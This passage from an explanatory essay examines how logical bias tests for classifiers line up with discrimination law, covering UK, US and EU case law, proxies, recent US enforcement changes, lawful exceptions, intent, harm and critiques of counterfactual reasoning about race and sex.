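In *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), a UK Supreme Court case, Lord Phillips later reviewed the disagreement. Lord Bridge, for the majority, asked whether Mr James would have received the same treatment as his wife but for his sex. Because he would have, the council had discriminated, whatever its motive. Lord Griffiths, in the minority, thought the council had charged Mr James because he was not a pensioner and could presumably afford to pay.

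The bias test can give either answer, depending on how the pool records its visitors. Let M mean being a man, S being at least 60 and O being at least 65. The rule for free entry is

Δ = o ∨ (s ∧ ¬m)

Quantifying M out gives ∀M·Δ = o, so only people aged 65 or over get in free regardless of sex. The biased decisions are those about people aged 60 to 64, including Mrs James's free entry and the charge for her husband.

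Now suppose the pool stores a single feature P, "of pensionable age", alongside sex. The rule becomes Δ = p. Changing M on Mr James's record leaves P false, so he still pays, and the test finds no bias. Lord Bridge rejected this view of the rule. The case note *Result Decides Discrimination not Motive* quotes the judgment as calling "pensionable age" "a convenient shorthand expression" for 60 in a woman and 65 in a man. It made no difference whether the council used the shorthand or spelled it out. A tester can apply the same principle by replacing p with its definition before quantifying.

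### What to hold fixed

The employers in *Bostock* relied on a similar shorthand. They argued that changing Mr Bostock's sex would also change his sexual orientation, because a woman attracted to men is not gay. They said the court should isolate the effect of sex by keeping his orientation the same and comparing him with a woman attracted to women. The majority instead kept his attraction to men the same.

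| Held fixed | Comparison for a man attracted to men | Employer's decision on that person | Is his dismissal biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sexual orientation | a woman attracted to women | fire | no |
| attraction to men | a woman attracted to men | keep | yes |

Gorsuch's best argument for the second comparison uses the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. A woman who applies to be a mechanic would have got the job if she were a man. But the employer could say that this comparison also changes whether she conforms to traditional gender roles. If that trait has to stay the same, her counterpart is a man who applies to be a secretary, and the employer would reject him too, so an openly sex-based rule would pass the test.

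The majority also considered an application form with a box for gay or transgender applicants to tick. The employer removes all information about sex, then rejects everyone who ticked the box. A classifier trained on these forms would never receive sex as an input, so changing the sex on a record could not affect its output. The majority still counted the employer's rule as sex discrimination, because applicants cannot decide whether to tick the box without thinking about their own sex.

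So a passed test is weak evidence if any unprotected feature is defined in terms of sex or race. The tester should replace such features with their definitions, as with pensionable age, or treat them as protected too.

### How far courts follow proxies

Most proxies have no definition to expand. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* reviews how European courts decide when using a proxy counts as direct discrimination. The courts ask whether the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic. Pregnancy is linked to sex in this way, and marriage is linked to sexual orientation in countries where same-sex couples cannot marry.

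UK courts look for an "exact correspondence". Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the criterion doesn't have to disadvantage everyone who has it. In *James*, the pension rule disadvantaged only men, although it made no difference to men of 65 or over. Living outside the lender's approved area would fail this test, because 10 of the people refused belong to group A. The lender's rule could still be indirect discrimination.

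Combinations of features can also qualify. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* gives the example of a school that once admitted only boys. If girls now go there too, having attended is weak evidence of a person's sex, but attendance combined with being above a certain age may identify only men. Sonna and Grastien's method, which checks whether a reason covers people of only one sex, could find such a combination. The method cannot detect imperfect proxies, but this matters less under the UK test than in a study of unequal rates.

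The EU's Court of Justice is more flexible. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief could be direct discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. But it did not accept that country of birth is inextricably linked to ethnic origin. Because the boundary is unclear, a developer cannot use a statistical threshold to determine which proxies are safe.

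But-for reasoning can also count too much as discrimination. In the UK case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would not have been in that position but for being a woman. The tribunal held that the breakdown of the relationship was the reason for her dismissal and her sex was only part of the background. The bias test gives the same result, because a classifier that dismissed anyone whose relationship with a manager had ended would make the same decision if only the recorded sex were changed. Counterfactual fairness, which also changes the effects of sex, might give the opposite result.

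Lord Phillips did not find the "but for" wording helpful and preferred to ask which facts the decision-maker had treated as decisive. In the *JFS* case, a Jewish school gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish, and refused a boy because his mother had converted through a non-Orthodox synagogue. Five of the nine judges upheld the finding of direct race discrimination, although Lord Phillips stressed that he was not criticising the school morally.

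When a person makes a decision, it can be difficult to find which facts were decisive. Lord Phillips imagines a shopkeeper who tells a fat black man, "I do not serve people like you." A court would have to work out which characteristic the shopkeeper meant. With a classifier, the tester can vary each characteristic separately or compute the sufficient reasons for the decision.

### US enforcement since April 2025

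The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII in 1991. But in April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), to end its use "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs all federal agencies to give such cases low priority, including those under Title VII. It also directs the Attorney General to start repealing disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds, and to look for grounds to challenge state laws.

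Agencies went further in 2026. In August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, joining the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and others (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The FTC argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). It had also voted to propose that employers no longer report workforce demographics (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). Without those reports, outsiders would find it harder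 to detect unequal rates.

Two organisations sued over some of these changes on 29 October 2026, after the CFPB removed or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules. Rouzer (2026) announced the lawsuit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the organisations. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

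These changes make the bias test more relevant to federal enforcement, because disparate treatment is the main theory that agencies still pursue. The postcode lender faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2024. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and many states have similar laws. An employer that relied only on passing the bias test would be unprepared for disparate-impact claims under federal or state law.

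The new policy also makes some repairs riskier. A model that uses race to cancel the effect of a proxy, like the counterfactually fair insurance rule, fails the bias test. It can also be challenged for treating people differently by race.

### The position in the EU

EU law also has both categories, but its direct discrimination is broader than disparate treatment in the US. It requires no intent, it can cover proxies inextricably linked to a protected feature, and an institution generally cannot justify it. A biased rejection is therefore stronger evidence of unlawful treatment in the EU than in the US. A passed test proves less, because the claimant may still argue from a proxy or from unequal effects. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* warns that even its own broader framework cannot certify a model as free of direct discrimination.

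The EU's AI Act adds a duty to examine the data behind high-risk systems for possible biases. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Discrimination law already applies to decisions made with these systems, and the postponement does not suspend it.

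### Lawful uses of a protected feature

The law sometimes allows a decision to depend on a protected feature. Title VII lets employers select by sex, religion or national origin, though not by race, when the characteristic is a genuine occupational qualification. UK law has a similar exception, which might allow a women's refuge to hire only women as counsellors. If K marks the exempt jobs, a tester can exclude such cases by adding ¬k to the formula for biased decisions, which leaves only the biased decisions about jobs that are not exempt.

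Age is a wider exception. A lender that refuses everyone under 18 makes biased decisions if age is protected, but it has a legal reason to refuse children. European law also allows employers to justify some direct age discrimination on grounds of social and economic policy, which would not justify direct discrimination by sex or race. In *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes (A Partnership)* (2012), which concerned a law firm's compulsory retirement age, the UK Supreme Court explained the difference on the basis that age is a continuum along which everybody moves, rather than "binary".

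The law on favouring a disadvantaged group varies more. Lord Phillips observed in *JFS* that English law, unlike the law of many countries, had no general defence for direct discrimination, even when a policy favours a minority to meet its special needs. He suggested this might be a defect.

US lenders can offer special purpose credit programs for underserved communities. Federal agencies encouraged these programs in 2022, but seven agencies withdrew that guidance in August 2026 (Volkova 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). The CFPB had already withdrawn its advice to lenders, calling it outdated after its fair-lending rules changed (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). If a classifier selects applicants for such a program by race, the bias test would give the same result before and after these changes, although the lender's legal risk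 has grown.

### Intent

In US disparate-treatment cases, the difference in treatment must be intentional. Under *Bostock*, an employer that knowingly applies a sex-based rule intends to discriminate by sex, even if its ultimate aim is something else. The employers in that case knew what their rule was, but a company may not know that its classifier has learned to use sex. *Bostock* does not settle whether such a company has the required intent. A company that keeps using the classifier after seeing the test results would probably find it harder to claim ignorance.

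Under UK law, a decision can be discriminatory without any intent to discriminate. In a case about grammar schools in Birmingham, girls needed higher exam marks than boys because there were fewer places for them. The council presumably wanted to admit pupils on merit, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated against the girls.

The design of a system can be evidence of what its owner chose. In one case, a court considered an algorithm that a food delivery platform used to rank its riders. The platform did not penalise riders for absences caused by accidents at work or technical failures, but it did penalise them for absences with other causes. According to *Counterfactual fairness: The case study of a food delivery platform's reputational-ranking algorithm*, this made clear that the platform ignored those other causes deliberately, not because of a technical limitation.

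### Whether anyone has been harmed

A person who sues normally has to show that they were treated worse. If no applicant has ever matched the rejected profile in a biased pair, the test has found a fault in the rule but nobody harmed by it. A biased admission does not harm the person admitted, but it can lead the tester to a rejected applicant with an otherwise identical profile.

The other person in the pair can be hypothetical. Under the UK's Race Relations Act 1976, the comparison was with how a person "treats or would treat" others, and European courts routinely use hypothetical comparisons. A rejected woman can therefore rely on the classifier's output for an otherwise identical man, even if no such man has applied.

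A job applicant still has to show that the recorded decision affected her. If a manager overruled the classifier and hired her, its biased output did not keep her from getting the job. If the test used an approximate formula, she would also need the output of the model the employer used.

### Can a tester change only race or sex?

Some scholars object to the idea of changing a person's race or sex while keeping everything else the same. In 2019 the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that things like a person's name, neighbourhood and education, and how other people respond to them, are part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society, rather than attributes separate from race. On her view, changing race alone therefore misrepresents what race is.

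Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied this argument to sex and machine learning in 2020. A causal graph might have an arrow from sex to an applicant's choice of university department, which treats the choice as an effect of sex. They argue that such features can be part of what makes sex a social category. If so, a tester can neither change sex while holding these features fixed nor treat them simply as effects of sex. The objection therefore applies to counterfactual fairness as well as to the bias test.

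One reply is that a classifier receives a record, not a person. Whatever race is, a tester can change the value in the race column and observe the output. This also answers a practical objection that *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* reports, that nobody can verify the effect of a characteristic nobody can manipulate. But the test then supports conclusions only about what the column measures. In the Adult data, for example, race is how people identified themselves, and the question about sex was worded to capture biological sex.

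Defenders of counterfactual analysis also argue that it forces auditors to say exactly which cause they mean, such as a recorded label or a wider social structure. The dispute in *Bostock* shows why this matters, since the answer depended on whether the comparison held orientation or attraction constant. The dispute also supports the critics, because logic alone could not determine which one to hold constant.

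Courts still compare claimants with hypothetical people, so such evidence still has some use in practice despite the objection. The objection gives more reason to doubt a passed test than a failed one. If changing the race column reverses a decision, the classifier uses that column, however one defines race. But a classifier that passes may still be responding to the names, neighbourhoods and schools that Kohler-Hausmann considers part of race.

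### What each finding can support

The table applies when the law covers the protected feature and the tester has confirmed the result on the model in use.

| Finding | What it can support | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| One biased decision against a real person | A claim that the person would have received a better decision but for the protected feature, or several such features together | Intent, where the law requires it; that no exception applies; that other members of the group fared worse |
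| A biased classifier | A finding that the rule uses a protected feature, and a search for people it has harmed | That any real person has received a biased decision; that the groups have different acceptance rates |
| A high count of biased decisions | If the count covers real decisions, an estimate of how many people the dependence affected, and evidence that it is not a rare accident | Which group does worse overall, unless the count records direction; disparate impact; harm to real people, if the count covers all possible instances |
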